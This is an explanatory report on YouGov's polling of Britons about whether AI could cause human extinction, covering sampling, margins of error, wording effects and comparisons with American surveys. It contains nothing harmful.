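# YouGov's UK tracker on the likelihood of AI ending the human race

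## What the tracker asks and how YouGov samples Britons

Since 2023, YouGov, a polling and market research company based in the United Kingdom, has repeatedly asked people in Britain how likely they think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause the end of the human race. Pollsters call a question a tracker when they repeat it in the same words at intervals to follow changes in the answers, and they call each round a wave.

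YouGov listed "robots/artificial intelligence" among possible causes of human extinction as early as 2016, when few Britons picked it. By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT had caught the public's attention and the idea was in the headlines. Senior figures in the field had backed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted people to be "reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this", according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023).

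A search did not find the tracker's results page on YouGov's UK site, so its exact wording, answer options, start date, frequency and usual sample size are unconfirmed. It may well be similar to another tracker on the site, *How intelligent Brits think robots are*, for which YouGov asks between 1,968 and 2,022 adults in Great Britain one multiple-choice question twice a year.

### From panel to percentage

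YouGov's respondents come from an online panel of people who have signed up to take its surveys and earn points for taking part. For each poll, YouGov draws a sample from this panel, usually of adults in Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales). These polls exclude Northern Ireland, which has about 3% of the UK's population. Some YouGov surveys cover the whole UK, so a careful reader will check which population a figure describes.

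The people who answer never match the population exactly, so YouGov weights the sample, counting some respondents more and others less until its make-up matches the population's. YouGov's *Survey Results* (2022) gives the figures for a poll of 1,747 adults in Great Britain on 21–23 January 2022. Only 145 Londoners took part, so YouGov counted them as 210, or nearly one and a half people each. It also counted the 766 men as 849 and the 482 respondents aged 65 or over as 407. For a poll of UK adults in December 2025, YouGov weighted by age, gender, education, region and social grade (a British classification based on occupation), using population estimates from the Office for National Statistics.

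Weighting can correct the number of pensioners in a sample, but not differences in opinion between pensioners who join an online panel and those who never go online. It is hard to say whether this matters for AI. People at ease with the internet might worry more about AI because they have read more about it, or less because computers don't frighten them. The effect can be large on other subjects. In 2022, Patrick Sturgis and Jouni Kuha compared British surveys of gambling harm and found far more harm in online polls such as YouGov's than in surveys with face-to-face interviews, probably in part because heavy gamblers often gamble online.

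The alternative is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. NatCen, a British social research institute, runs such a panel and surveyed it in November 2024 for *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* The UK government's own tracker, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, instead adds some 200 interviews with digitally excluded adults, whom an online panel misses. Both methods cost more than a standard online poll, and most research on AI attitudes uses neither. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 112 studies, of which only 18% used probability samples. Another 39% adjusted an online sample with quotas or weights, which is roughly YouGov's method, and 43% made no adjustment.

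An unrepresentative panel is less of a problem for a tracker than for a single poll. If the share of people who expect AI to cause human extinction were always three points higher on YouGov's panel than among Britons generally, every wave would be three points too high, but the change from one wave to the next would still be right. That holds only while the bias stays constant, and it may change as members join and leave the panel.

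### How much of a change is chance

Even a perfectly drawn sample differs a little from the population by luck. The margin of error is the range within which a poll figure may differ from the true one through the chance of who was in the sample. For a share $p$ among $n$ respondents, the usual formula is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where 1.96 is the multiplier that makes the range wide enough to catch the true figure in 95 samples out of 100.

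If 20% of people in a wave of 2,000 give some answer, the standard error is about 0.89 percentage points and the margin of error is about 1.8 points either way, so the true figure probably lies between 18.2% and 21.8%.

The margin of error is larger for a change between two waves than for a single wave, because both waves have sampling error. It is the single-wave margin multiplied by the square root of two, here about 2.5 points. A move from 20% to 22% could therefore easily be chance, while a move from 20% to 23% probably is not. Rounding to whole numbers can also make the published change up to a point larger or smaller than the change in the unrounded figures. Even if opinion stayed the same, about one comparison in twenty would exceed the margin by chance, so a long run of waves is likely to include a "significant" jump that reflects only sampling error.

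The margin of error is much larger for smaller groups. The January 2022 poll had 162 respondents aged 18 to 24. If 20% of them chose an answer, the formula gives a margin of more than six points, so most changes among young adults from one wave to the next can't be distinguished from sampling error.

These calculations assume random sampling, which an opt-in panel only approximates. Weighting also widens the margin, because counting some people more than others has an effect like shrinking the sample. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,132 American adult citizens, has a stated margin of 4 points, while the simple formula gives at most 2.9. If the British margins widened by the same proportion, the 1.8 points in the example would become about 2.4, and the 2.5 points for a difference would become about 3.4. These estimates are rough, because YouGov weights its American and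 British samples differently and rounds the margin it publishes. They do suggest treating a change of two or three points between neighbouring waves as no change.

### Four ways to ask about extinction

YouGov has asked Britons several similar-sounding questions, with very different results. In 2023, 17% picked AI as one of the most likely causes of human extinction. In December 2025, 75% were concerned that it could threaten humanity. These questions measure different things, so the 58-point difference between them is not a rise over time.

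The tracker is a **likelihood question**, in which people say how likely they think it is that AI will end the human race. Of the four types, this is the closest to asking for a forecast. But such questions usually specify neither a period nor a probability. One respondent may be thinking of the next ten years and another of the next thousand, and "somewhat likely" might mean a 20% chance to one person and a 60% chance to another. So if a fifth of Britons answer "likely", it does not mean that the British public puts the chance at one in five.

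Even when a question names a period, the answers can be hard to interpret. In January 2022 YouGov asked how likely it was that "a human extinction event" of any kind would happen "in your lifetime", with four answers from "very likely" to "very unlikely", plus "don't know". Among 18–24-year-olds, 13% thought it likely, compared with 4% of those aged 65 or over. Pessimism among young people may explain some of that gap, but some of it is surely because they expect to have more years left to live.

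In a **concern question**, people say how worried they are. In the best-known example, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), YouGov asked 20,810 US adults on 3 April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In online discussion of the poll that month, one critic pointed out that people can interpret this in two ways. They may report how worried they are given how probable they think the event is, or how bad it would be if it happened. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is very improbable might still answer "very concerned", since it seems odd to tell a pollster that the end of humanity doesn't concern you much. The critic expected this to raise the reported level of concern slightly.

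The objection looks right, though the size of the effect is a guess. To measure it, a pollster would have to ask the same people a concern question and a likelihood question on the same day. A concern question can measure unease, which may matter more in politics than anyone's private forecast, but it can't measure how many people expect the event. The British version of December 2025 is even looser, because YouGov reports concern that AI "could eventually pose a threat to humanity", and many threats to humanity would not kill everyone.

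In a **top-three question**, respondents pick causes from a list. The January 2022 list had ten threats, including nuclear war, climate change, the bees dying out and an alien invasion, and respondents could select up to three as "the most likely to cause human extinction". The answers rank the threats against one another but don't measure how likely any of them is. In that poll, 79% thought an extinction event unlikely in their lifetime, but only 14% answered "don't know" when choosing causes, so people who think extinction unlikely will still name a cause. In the 2023 repeat, AI's share had risen by ten points since the year before, but YouGov found Britons no more likely than before to expect extinction within their lifetime.

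The label in the list also pairs AI with robots, though this probably doesn't matter much. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2018 American survey in which it made little difference whether people were asked about AI, robots or both. However, that survey asked which applications use the technology, and it predates ChatGPT.

The newest of the four is the **realistic-prospect question**, from YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), dated 10 September 2026. Respondents say whether they regard AI ending all human life as "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This is a lower bar than likelihood. People buy insurance because a house fire is a realistic prospect, though hardly anyone thinks their own house is likely to burn down. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could consistently call it realistic here and unlikely in the tracker.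 The result measures how many people take the idea seriously, so it belongs on a different line of the chart from the tracker's figures.

### Whether people have an opinion to measure

A more basic doubt about all four types is that most people have spent little time thinking about whether AI will end the human race, and make up an answer when a pollster asks. Another participant in the 2023 discussion argued that such answers do not reflect real belief, because they shift easily and have no bearing on how people vote or whom they trust. On this view, the answers depend mostly on the wording of the question, and may also depend heavily on the questions that come before it. The American concern question, for instance, was the last of three in its poll.

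There is decent evidence that most Britons give little thought to AI causing human extinction. In the week of the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted in November 2023, only 18% said their first thought on hearing of AI was the risk to humanity's survival, while half thought first of everyday effects such as those on jobs, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*. Dreksler and colleagues conclude from their review that survey results on AI depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

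However, wording does not always sway people. Later in April 2023, YouGov split its American respondents into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% in the group given no background, 61% in the group given the case for a pause, and 60% in the group given the case for and against. The test was modest because it concerned a policy question and kept the core wording the same, but people with no views at all should have been easier to sway.

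Someone replied in the same discussion that most people lack real beliefs on most topics, so AI is no special case, and that the results still hint at how worried the public would be if AI became more prominent. The question's wording may partly explain the level of the results, but a tracker, unlike a single poll, repeats the same wording in every wave, so a change between waves needs some other explanation. Dreksler and colleagues also favour regular surveys with consistent questions, but because AI changes so fast that researchers are studying attitudes to a moving target. They count the lack of good tracking studies among the main gaps in the field. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* also notes a shortage of long-run figures and counts two recurring YouGov surveys among the few sources.

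The first-thought question offers a small check on the idea. When YouGov asked it earlier in 2023, 17% thought first of AI's apocalyptic potential and 52% of everyday effects, almost the same as in November. Improvised answers can evidently be steady in the aggregate. But the totals could also stay steady if people changed their minds in opposite directions, and a poll that draws a fresh sample each time cannot track individuals.

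Even when the wording stays identical, what respondents picture when they read "AI" can change. In early 2023 they probably pictured a chatbot that wrote passable essays. By late 2026 they may picture an agent that sends their email and does their shopping. If the tracker's figures shift over those years, some people may have changed their minds about the old danger, while others may in effect be answering about a new one.

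## How British answers have moved since 2023

The search found neither the tracker's results page nor its percentages elsewhere, so any change in its results since 2023 is unconfirmed, as are the share answering "don't know" and any differences by age, sex or party. The best substitute is the top-three question, which YouGov asked Britons at least five times between 2016 and 2025. It can show whether AI has gained on nuclear war and climate change as a perceived threat, but not whether more people expect the human race to end.

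### AI among the causes of extinction

| Fieldwork | Adults in Great Britain | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–12 September 2016 | 1,581 | 5% | 38% | 31% | 27% |
| 21–23 January 2022 | 1,747 | 7% | 43% | 42% | 30% |
| Late February 2022 | – | 7% | 61% | 41% | – |
| 31 May–1 June 2023 | 2,076 | 17% | 55% | 38% | 29% |
| 20–21 January 2025 | 2,225 | – | about two thirds | – | – |

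Respondents could pick up to three causes. A dash marks an unconfirmed figure.

Several of the dates and sample sizes come from Clive Field, who catalogues British surveys that touch on religion. YouGov's polls qualify because their list of possible causes of human extinction includes a religious apocalypse. Field's *Anticipated timing of human extinction and its likely causes* covers the 2016 poll, and his *Likelihood of various human extinction events and the need for government contingency* covers the 2023 poll. The entries give no percentages, so this report matches them to YouGov's published results by topic and date.

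AI's share was only 5% in 2016. YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most* discusses nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, meteor strikes (26%) and even zombies, but doesn't mention AI. By January 2022 AI's share had risen to 7%, level with solar flares and well behind the bees dying out (16%). That two-point rise is only just outside the simple margin of error of 1.6 points, and rounding or weighting could easily account for the difference.

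The rise from 7% to 17% is far too big to be explained by sampling error. The margin of error for this comparison is about 2 points, or 2.8 if weighting widens it as much as in YouGov's American poll. Even if rounding has exaggerated the rise by a full point, the remaining nine points are more than three times the wider margin. The list of options may have changed slightly, since Field's keywords for 2023 include a zombie apocalypse, which was not an option in January 2022. But an extra option would, if anything, have reduced the share who chose AI.

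AI probably stood at 7% both in January 2022 and in a second poll, which YouGov ran after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. In 2023 YouGov dated the 7% to February 2022 and called AI the only cause to have gained in the 15 months since. That fits the second poll but not the January one, because nuclear war was at 43% in January, 61% after the invasion and 55% in 2023. YouGov described every other cause in the second poll as "effectively unchanged".

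### What may have caused the jump

YouGov's fieldwork began on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement may not have caused the ten-point rise. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, and in May Hinton left Google and began warning publicly about the technology. No known wave of the survey took place between February 2022 and the end of May 2023, so AI's share could have risen over several months or within two days.

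For nuclear war, the event and the change in answers were much closer together. Its share rose by 18 points in the weeks between the two polls of early 2022, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the obvious reason. Answers to this question can therefore move quickly with the news, but they don't always. The pandemic's share was 27% in 2016 and 30% in January 2022, which YouGov said was within the margin of error, even though Covid had killed millions of people in between. Perhaps living through a pandemic persuaded people that humanity survives them. In the January 2022 poll, 45% said the response to Covid had not changed their confidence that humanity would survive an extinction threat, while 19% said it had increased their confidence and 25% said it had decreased it.

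An actual pandemic hardly moved the pandemic figure. If warnings alone can raise the AI figure by ten points, the top-three question may respond most to dangers people have heard about but not yet lived through. This is speculation from three cases, but if correct, it is a reason to doubt that AI's rise reflects a considered reassessment of the risk.

The jump in nuclear war's share began with a news event but had not faded almost three years later. *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, from the London branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (London CND), puts the share at two thirds in the next known wave, which Field's *Likelihood of various human extinction events* dates to 20–21 January 2025. London CND has an interest in the result, but its figure for 2023, "just over 50%", agrees with YouGov's 55%. The war in Ukraine was still going on in January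 2025, which may be why the nuclear figure stayed up. Coverage of AI also continued, so AI's share may well have held too, but the last confirmed figure is 17%, from 2023.

### Who picked AI in 2022

The only detailed breakdown confirmed for the top-three question is from YouGov's January 2022 poll, before ChatGPT was released. In that poll, 8% of men and 7% of women picked AI. By age, the figures were 10% of 18–24-year-olds, 6% of those aged 25 to 49, and 8% in each of the two older groups. All of these differences could be due to chance. The youngest group and the 25–49s differ by four points, and the margin of error for that comparison is about five points.

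Politics may have mattered a little. Among people who had voted Conservative in 2019, 10% picked AI, compared with 6% of Labour voters and 3% of Liberal Democrat voters. The four-point gap between Conservative and Labour voters is just over the simple margin of error (3.3 points) but under the wider one (about 4.5). The gap between people who voted to leave the European Union (9%) and those who voted to remain (5%) is somewhat more reliable, because both groups were larger.

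Part of this pattern may come from how people used their three picks. Only 30% of Conservative voters chose climate change, compared with 61% of Labour voters, so more Conservatives had a pick left for something else. But another question in the same poll points to a real difference in outlook. YouGov asked whether extinction, if it came, was more likely to come from technology, such as AI or nuclear weapons, or from an environmental cause. Among Conservatives, 31% chose technology, compared with 22% of Labour voters. The two explanations are hard to separate, since someone who doubts that climate change could end humanity will lean towards technology on both questions. These splits also date from a time when 7% of people picked AI, so they are a poor guide to who worries about it now.

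More people answered "don't know" than picked AI. In the full sample, 14% answered "don't know" on the likely causes, 22% on technology or the environment, and 27% on how many years humanity has left. On the likely causes, more women (16%) than men (12%) gave this answer, as did more people in the lower social grades (18%) than in the higher ones (12%).

### Whether people expect extinction sooner

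AI's share more than doubled, but the expectation of extinction hardly changed. In January 2022, 9% of Britons thought a human extinction event was very or somewhat likely in their lifetime. YouGov gives a range of 9–11% for 2023 and concludes that there was no increase. The figure rose by at most two points, which is about the margin of error for the difference.

These two results are consistent if people changed their minds about what might end humanity but not about whether anything would. Someone who ranked AI fifth among threats in 2022 and third in 2023 would have joined the 17%, even if they still thought the overall danger was tiny. The jump in the top-three question is therefore no evidence that the tracker's likelihood figure rose at the same time. Answers to the lifetime question, which is closer in form to the tracker, barely changed. But that question covers every cause of extinction,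 so a rise in the share expecting AI to be the cause might not show up in the total.

Britons had already become gloomier about humanity's long-term prospects before ChatGPT was released and before YouGov's tracker began in 2023, for reasons that probably had little to do with AI. YouGov found that the share who thought humans would never die out fell by seven points between 2016 and January 2022, to 23%, while the share expecting extinction within 500 years rose by five points, to 15%. Older people seem to have changed most. The share of over-65s who thought humanity would last forever fell from about 42% in 2016 to 29% in 2022, while among the youngest adults it went from 9% to 11%.

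The January 2022 poll, conducted over one weekend, also shows that comparing even similar questions can mislead. Although 9% thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime, only 3% answered "less than 100 years" when YouGov asked the same people how long humans would take to die out. Among 18–24-year-olds, the figures were 13% and 3%. Some respondents may have pictured an extinction event that starts soon but leaves survivors for centuries, while others may have answered a strange question quickly.

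### Concern in 2025 and 2026

The 75% comes from a YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults on 4 December 2025, which asked about concern that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. 29% were very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned, and these add up to 74% rather than 75% because of rounding. Another 20% were not very or not at all concerned, and about 5% had no opinion. The simple margin of error on the 75% is 2.4 points, much smaller than the effect of the wording.

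Unfamiliarity with AI can't account for all of this concern. YouGov found that 34% of adults had used AI tools frequently over the previous year and 25% had used them occasionally. Even if every unconcerned adult were among these users, more than half of the users would still be concerned.

There is no earlier result for the same question, so the 75% is not evidence of a rise. When YouGov asked people whether their trust in AI had changed over the past year, 24% said it had decreased, 20% said it had increased, and half said it had stayed the same. The slight net loss of trust is barely outside the margin of error, and people's memories of their past opinions are unreliable.

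Survey results can depend heavily on how strong the wording is. King's College London surveyed 2,000 people in the UK for an April 2026 report and found that 41% were afraid of AI. When asked whether AI was positive for humanity, 24% agreed and 39% disagreed. Between a quarter and a third answered "don't know" to each statement, compared with about 5% who gave no opinion on YouGov's concern question. The surveys differ too much to compare directly, but many of the 45% who told YouGov they were "somewhat concerned" probably have no firm view and chose a mild answer that was available.

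YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026, after what the company described as a week of warnings about the technology's risks. On 10 September YouGov asked the realistic-prospect question as one of its Daily Questions, which are quick single-question polls. The headline is about worry over AI's impact in general, which would include jobs as well as survival, so it doesn't establish that more Britons expect extinction.

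The timing also resembles that of 2023, when YouGov polled people just as the Center for AI Safety's statement came out. A pollster who asks about AI mainly when people are frightened of it will tend to find high levels of worry and may miss any decline between scares. A tracker with waves at fixed intervals mostly avoids this because some waves fall in quiet weeks.

### Why the same public gives 9%, 17% and 75%

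The lowest of the three figures comes from Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024). The think tank asked people in the UK which three things were most likely to wipe out humanity within a century, without giving them a list. It estimates that 9% of British adults would name AI, about the same as natural disasters (10%). Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction with 42%, and pandemics with 37%.

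Some people who would tick "robots/artificial intelligence" on YouGov's list will not think of AI without one. The 9% therefore measures how many people already have AI in mind as a cause of extinction, while the 17% also includes those who find it plausible once they see it listed. The 100-year limit may lower the 9% further, since YouGov's list question has no time limit.

Rethink Priorities observes that its ranking agrees well with YouGov's from 2023. Both rankings do put AI behind the big three threats, and it is reassuring that two such different methods agree on this. But they differ on the order at the top, with climate change leading by 16 points in Rethink Priorities' unprompted survey and nuclear war leading by 17 in YouGov's.

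In January 2022, most Britons did not regard AI as a leading candidate for ending the human race. YouGov's results from that month suggest that competition with nuclear war, climate change and pandemics for respondents' three picks explains only part of AI's modest share in both surveys. The percentages for all the causes add up to 203, so the 86% of people who named any cause made about 2.4 picks each on average. More than a quarter of all respondents must therefore have left at least one pick unused, and most of them could have added AI without dropping another cause but didn't.

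In the concern question, respondents consider AI alone, under the looser wording about a threat to humanity, and anyone who is at least "somewhat" concerned counts towards the 75%. A woman who thinks nuclear war and climate change are the great dangers might also feel uneasy about AI without having examined why. She would not name AI unprompted, and she would probably not tick it on the list. She would say she was somewhat concerned, and she might well answer "unlikely" in the tracker. Her four answers are consistent, and a public made up largely of people like her would produce results much like the real ones.

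Some of the difference between 17% and 75% could still be a real change, since the polls are two and a half years apart, but there is no way to tell how much. The three figures don't rise steadily over time, because the 17% is from 2023 and the 9% is from a 2024 report.

None of these designs measures how probable people think extinction is. The polling company Public First has tried asking for a numerical probability, which can distinguish someone who puts the chance at 1% from someone who puts it at 40%, when both might answer "unlikely". But many people are uncomfortable with small probabilities, and some say 50% when they mean that they have no idea. A few such answers can distort the mean. If 80 people in a group of 100 say 1% and the other 20 say 50%, the mean is 10.8% but the median is 1%, so pollsters should report the median alongside the mean.

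One of Public First's UK surveys also gives some idea of what the 75% may have had in mind. In that survey, 66% of UK adults thought it likely that AI would increase unemployment, and the risk that worried people most was fake images or videos made to damage someone's reputation. Someone worried about mass unemployment or widespread fakes could sincerely call AI a threat to humanity without having thought about extinction.

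## How British and American answers compare

American results on extinction by AI are easier to find than British ones. Since April 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how worried they are that AI could bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". The British tracker measures perceived likelihood rather than worry, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the American results give a fair idea of how opinion there has changed.

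### The American concern question

| Fieldwork | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 14% | 23% | 37% |
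| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |

A dash marks an unconfirmed figure. The late 2024 total comes from Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, an article on a marketing website. The June 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025).

Concern fell by seven points between November 2023 and the end of 2024, even as AI improved. That drop is too large to be chance, since the margin of error for the comparison is about 3.6 points, or 5 if weighting widens it as much as in the March 2025 poll. By June 2025 concern was back at 43%. The six-point rise since March is less certain, because the margin for those two polls is about 5.6 points after allowing for weighting.

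The wording of the question stayed the same, but the questions before it changed. In the first poll, it followed one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". In March 2025, YouGov put it after a list of fifteen other worries, such as deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) and the loss of privacy. Extinction may have seemed unlikely to people who had just thought about those worries, so the new order could explain part of the fall.

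The overall result for the latest known wave, in September 2026, is unconfirmed. Two other results suggest that Americans as a whole had not become much more worried by spring 2026. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April, 54% felt cautious about advances in AI and 47% felt concerned, the same as in March 2025. A few weeks earlier, YouGov had asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. Since "a technology" covers nuclear weapons as well as AI, this figure should be at least as high as one for AI alone.

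### The change of wording in April 2023

The first American poll drew criticism on social media and in the press, and YouGov ran the second a few days later, partly in response. In the second poll, YouGov first asked how likely the human race was to end, from any cause, within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years, and how concerned respondents were about that. Respondents then considered AI alongside eight other possible causes, including nuclear weapons, an asteroid and an act of God. YouGov asked them how likely AI was to end humanity and, unless they called this impossible, how concerned they were about it. YouGov also dropped a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the one about "profound risks" later in the survey.

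One in ten called extinction by AI impossible. Across the whole sample, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, the same share as in the first poll.

This is good evidence that the earlier questions had not frightened people into their answers, and that the 46% did not depend on considering AI in isolation. It is weaker evidence about the effect of wording, because YouGov barely changed the concern question and did not try a milder phrase than "the end of the human race" or a different word from "concerned". YouGov also made all its changes at once, so two effects could have cancelled out. Screening out people who thought extinction by AI impossible should lower concern, if it has any effect, while thinking about several ways humanity could end might raise it. And with 1,000 respondents, the poll could easily have missed an effect of two or three points.

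Another result in the same poll does show a wording effect. Before the poll mentioned any cause, 43% of respondents were concerned about the human race ending. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end the human race has reason to fear its end in general, so naming a cause seems to raise the figure. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. The British tracker also names a cause, so the same fallacy may inflate its results.

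The second poll also comes close to testing the complaint that concern questions overstate how many people expect the event, since it asked the same people both kinds of question. It found that 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity, nearly the same as the 46% who were concerned about it. The concern wording therefore doesn't appear to have raised the figure for AI much, although answering the likelihood question first may have encouraged people to be consistent. The answers differed more for an act of God, which 62% thought at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity but only 42% were concerned about. Of the nine causes, AI ranked fifth for concern and seventh for likelihood.

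An online panel with too many keen AI users would overstate American concern about extinction, and perhaps British concern as well. In April 2023, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age probably explains part of this gap, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, twice the share among those aged 65 or over. In late 2024, according to Nanji, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall.

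### Likelihood in the two countries

The 44% is the closest American match to the British tracker, but there is no confirmed tracker percentage to compare it with. The answer options might also differ. The American question included "impossible" as an option, which may lead people who think extinction by AI is very unlikely, but can't rule it out, to choose a higher answer than they otherwise would.

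Other American likelihood questions have produced very different figures. On 14 April 2023, three days after YouGov's second poll ended, Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 US adults, partly to replicate YouGov's work with other wordings. It estimated that 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Adding a deadline and using a different scale was enough to halve YouGov's figure within a week. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 for The Argument, an American magazine, about a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

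A Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025 reportedly found that 53% of Americans thought AI likely to destroy humanity. Its exact question and sample are unconfirmed. If the question used the word "destroy", some respondents may have pictured a collapse of civilisation that left survivors. The wording of the American polls varies too much for their figures to be read as a trend, and a British percentage could look high or low depending on which American figure it was compared with.

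The two countries are easier to compare on extinction from any cause. In April 2023, YouGov found that 18% of Americans thought the human race at least somewhat likely to end within the next decade. About seven weeks later, 9–11% of Britons thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime. Most people expect to live for more than ten years, so the British figure should be higher if the two publics had the same outlook. The gap of at least seven points is too large to be due to chance. The questions were not identical, and Americans rated several periods in turn, but Americans do seem to have been more pessimistic. Religion may be one reason, since many Americans thought an act of God could plausibly end humanity.

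The age gap in British answers about people's own lifetimes could simply reflect how many years they have left. The American question avoids this problem because everyone was judging the same ten years. Among Americans under 30, 30% thought humanity likely to end within the next decade, compared with 13% of those aged 65 or over, so young Americans, at least, were more pessimistic.

### The top-three question in the two countries

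The top-three question is the only one about AI that matches closely across the two countries. In Britain, 17% picked "robots/artificial intelligence" in 2023. In the United States, 16% did when YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens on 14–16 August 2025. The percentages for the other leading answers are also similar. In both countries, 55% picked nuclear war. In Britain, 38% picked climate change and 29% a pandemic, compared with 34% and 26% in the United States.

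For AI, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.7 points, or 3.5 after allowing for weighting, so the two publics could differ by a few points in either direction. A bigger problem is that the polls are more than two years apart. The British and American shares for nuclear war are identical if the British figure is from 2023, but the British share had risen to about two thirds by January 2025, more than ten points above the American result from August 2025. The British share for AI may have changed too. YouGov labels the American question "Tracking", so it has probably asked it at other times, and an American poll from 2023 would make a much better comparison.

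In the American poll, 21% of adults under 30 chose AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 or over, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The British poll of January 2022 found no clear difference by age, but it was taken before ChatGPT was released.

### Why Britain's 75% has no American counterpart

In December 2025, 75% of UK adults were concerned about AI eventually posing "a threat to humanity". In June 2025, 43% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. Because the questions differed, these figures do not show that Britons are far more frightened than Americans.

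In YouGov's American poll of March 2025, concern about AI varied widely with the danger named. The same people rated each danger on the same scale, from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all". 85% were concerned about deepfakes, 80% about the manipulation of human behaviour and 70% about the creation of harmful weapons, but only 37% about the end of the human race. Americans might well have answered the British question much as Britons did.

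YouGov asked Britons the realistic-prospect question on 10 September 2026, close to the date of the latest American wave. The question is no closer in meaning to the American one, though, because people can regard a distant prospect as realistic without being concerned about it.

### Party and ideology

American opinion on the subject now divides along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. If moderates fell between the two groups, about half of all Americans would be concerned, more than in any earlier wave, but that is a guess.

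The divide seems recent. In March 2025, 41% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans expected AI's effects on society to be negative. That August, YouGov found that 36% in each party thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, and slightly more Republicans than Democrats felt negative about AI in general. By early 2026, YouGov reported that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about a technology ending the human race. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks "very serious". Those risks need not include extinction, and party is not the same as ideology, but Democrats were more worried than Republicans in both 2026 results.

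The top-three question had the opposite result. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans picked AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. The difference is small enough to be chance. It could also be because 56% of Democrats used one of their three picks on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

British voters showed a similar pattern in January 2022, when people who had voted Conservative in 2019 were a little more likely than Labour voters to pick AI. Yet 70% of the Conservative voters thought an extinction event in their lifetime very unlikely, compared with 53% of Labour voters, so picking AI from the list is a poor sign of how worried a party's voters are. Some of the 17-point gap must be due to age, since older people lean Conservative and have fewer years left.

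No British table by party after 2022 is confirmed for any of the questions about AI and extinction, so it is unknown whether Britons now divide as Americans do. The 2022 tables are not enough to tell, because a divide can appear later. American liberals and conservatives were only three points apart in 2023, with conservatives slightly more concerned, and those figures gave no sign of the 2026 gap.

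## How the polling was used in UK AI-policy debate

A search of Hansard (the official record of Parliament), select committee reports, think-tank papers, campaign websites and the press found no citation of YouGov's likelihood tracker. The search may have missed a speech or briefing that quoted it, but the tracker does not seem to have been a standard reference in British arguments about AI. Campaigners relied mostly on polls they had paid YouGov to run, while YouGov used some of its other questions to comment on political events.

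PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, keeps a list called *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*. A 2024 version does not include the tracker. Its YouGov results for Britain are about stopping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. For the chance of extinction, it cites Public First, whose UK respondents put it at 9%. Perhaps a probability, or a majority in favour of a policy, makes a better argument than the share of people who answer "likely".

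### Contingency plans in 2023

In 2023, Rishi Sunak publicly reassured people about AI in response to the Center for AI Safety's statement, not to a poll. YouGov published its results the following week and used them to suggest that most Britons would probably approve of his response.

YouGov found that 64% of Britons wanted the government to develop realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points from 2022 and 37 points from 2016. Since 2022, support for planning had risen by twice as many points as the share who picked AI as a likely cause of extinction.

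About as many people wanted plans for AI as for meteorites (62%) and for volcanic eruptions or tsunamis (64%). Far more wanted them for nuclear threats (88%), pandemics (87%) and climate change (82%). Planning for a remote danger is sensible if the danger is bad enough, and survey respondents give up nothing by saying yes. The AI figure is therefore good evidence that the public would support preparations, but it doesn't show much about how many people expected to need them.

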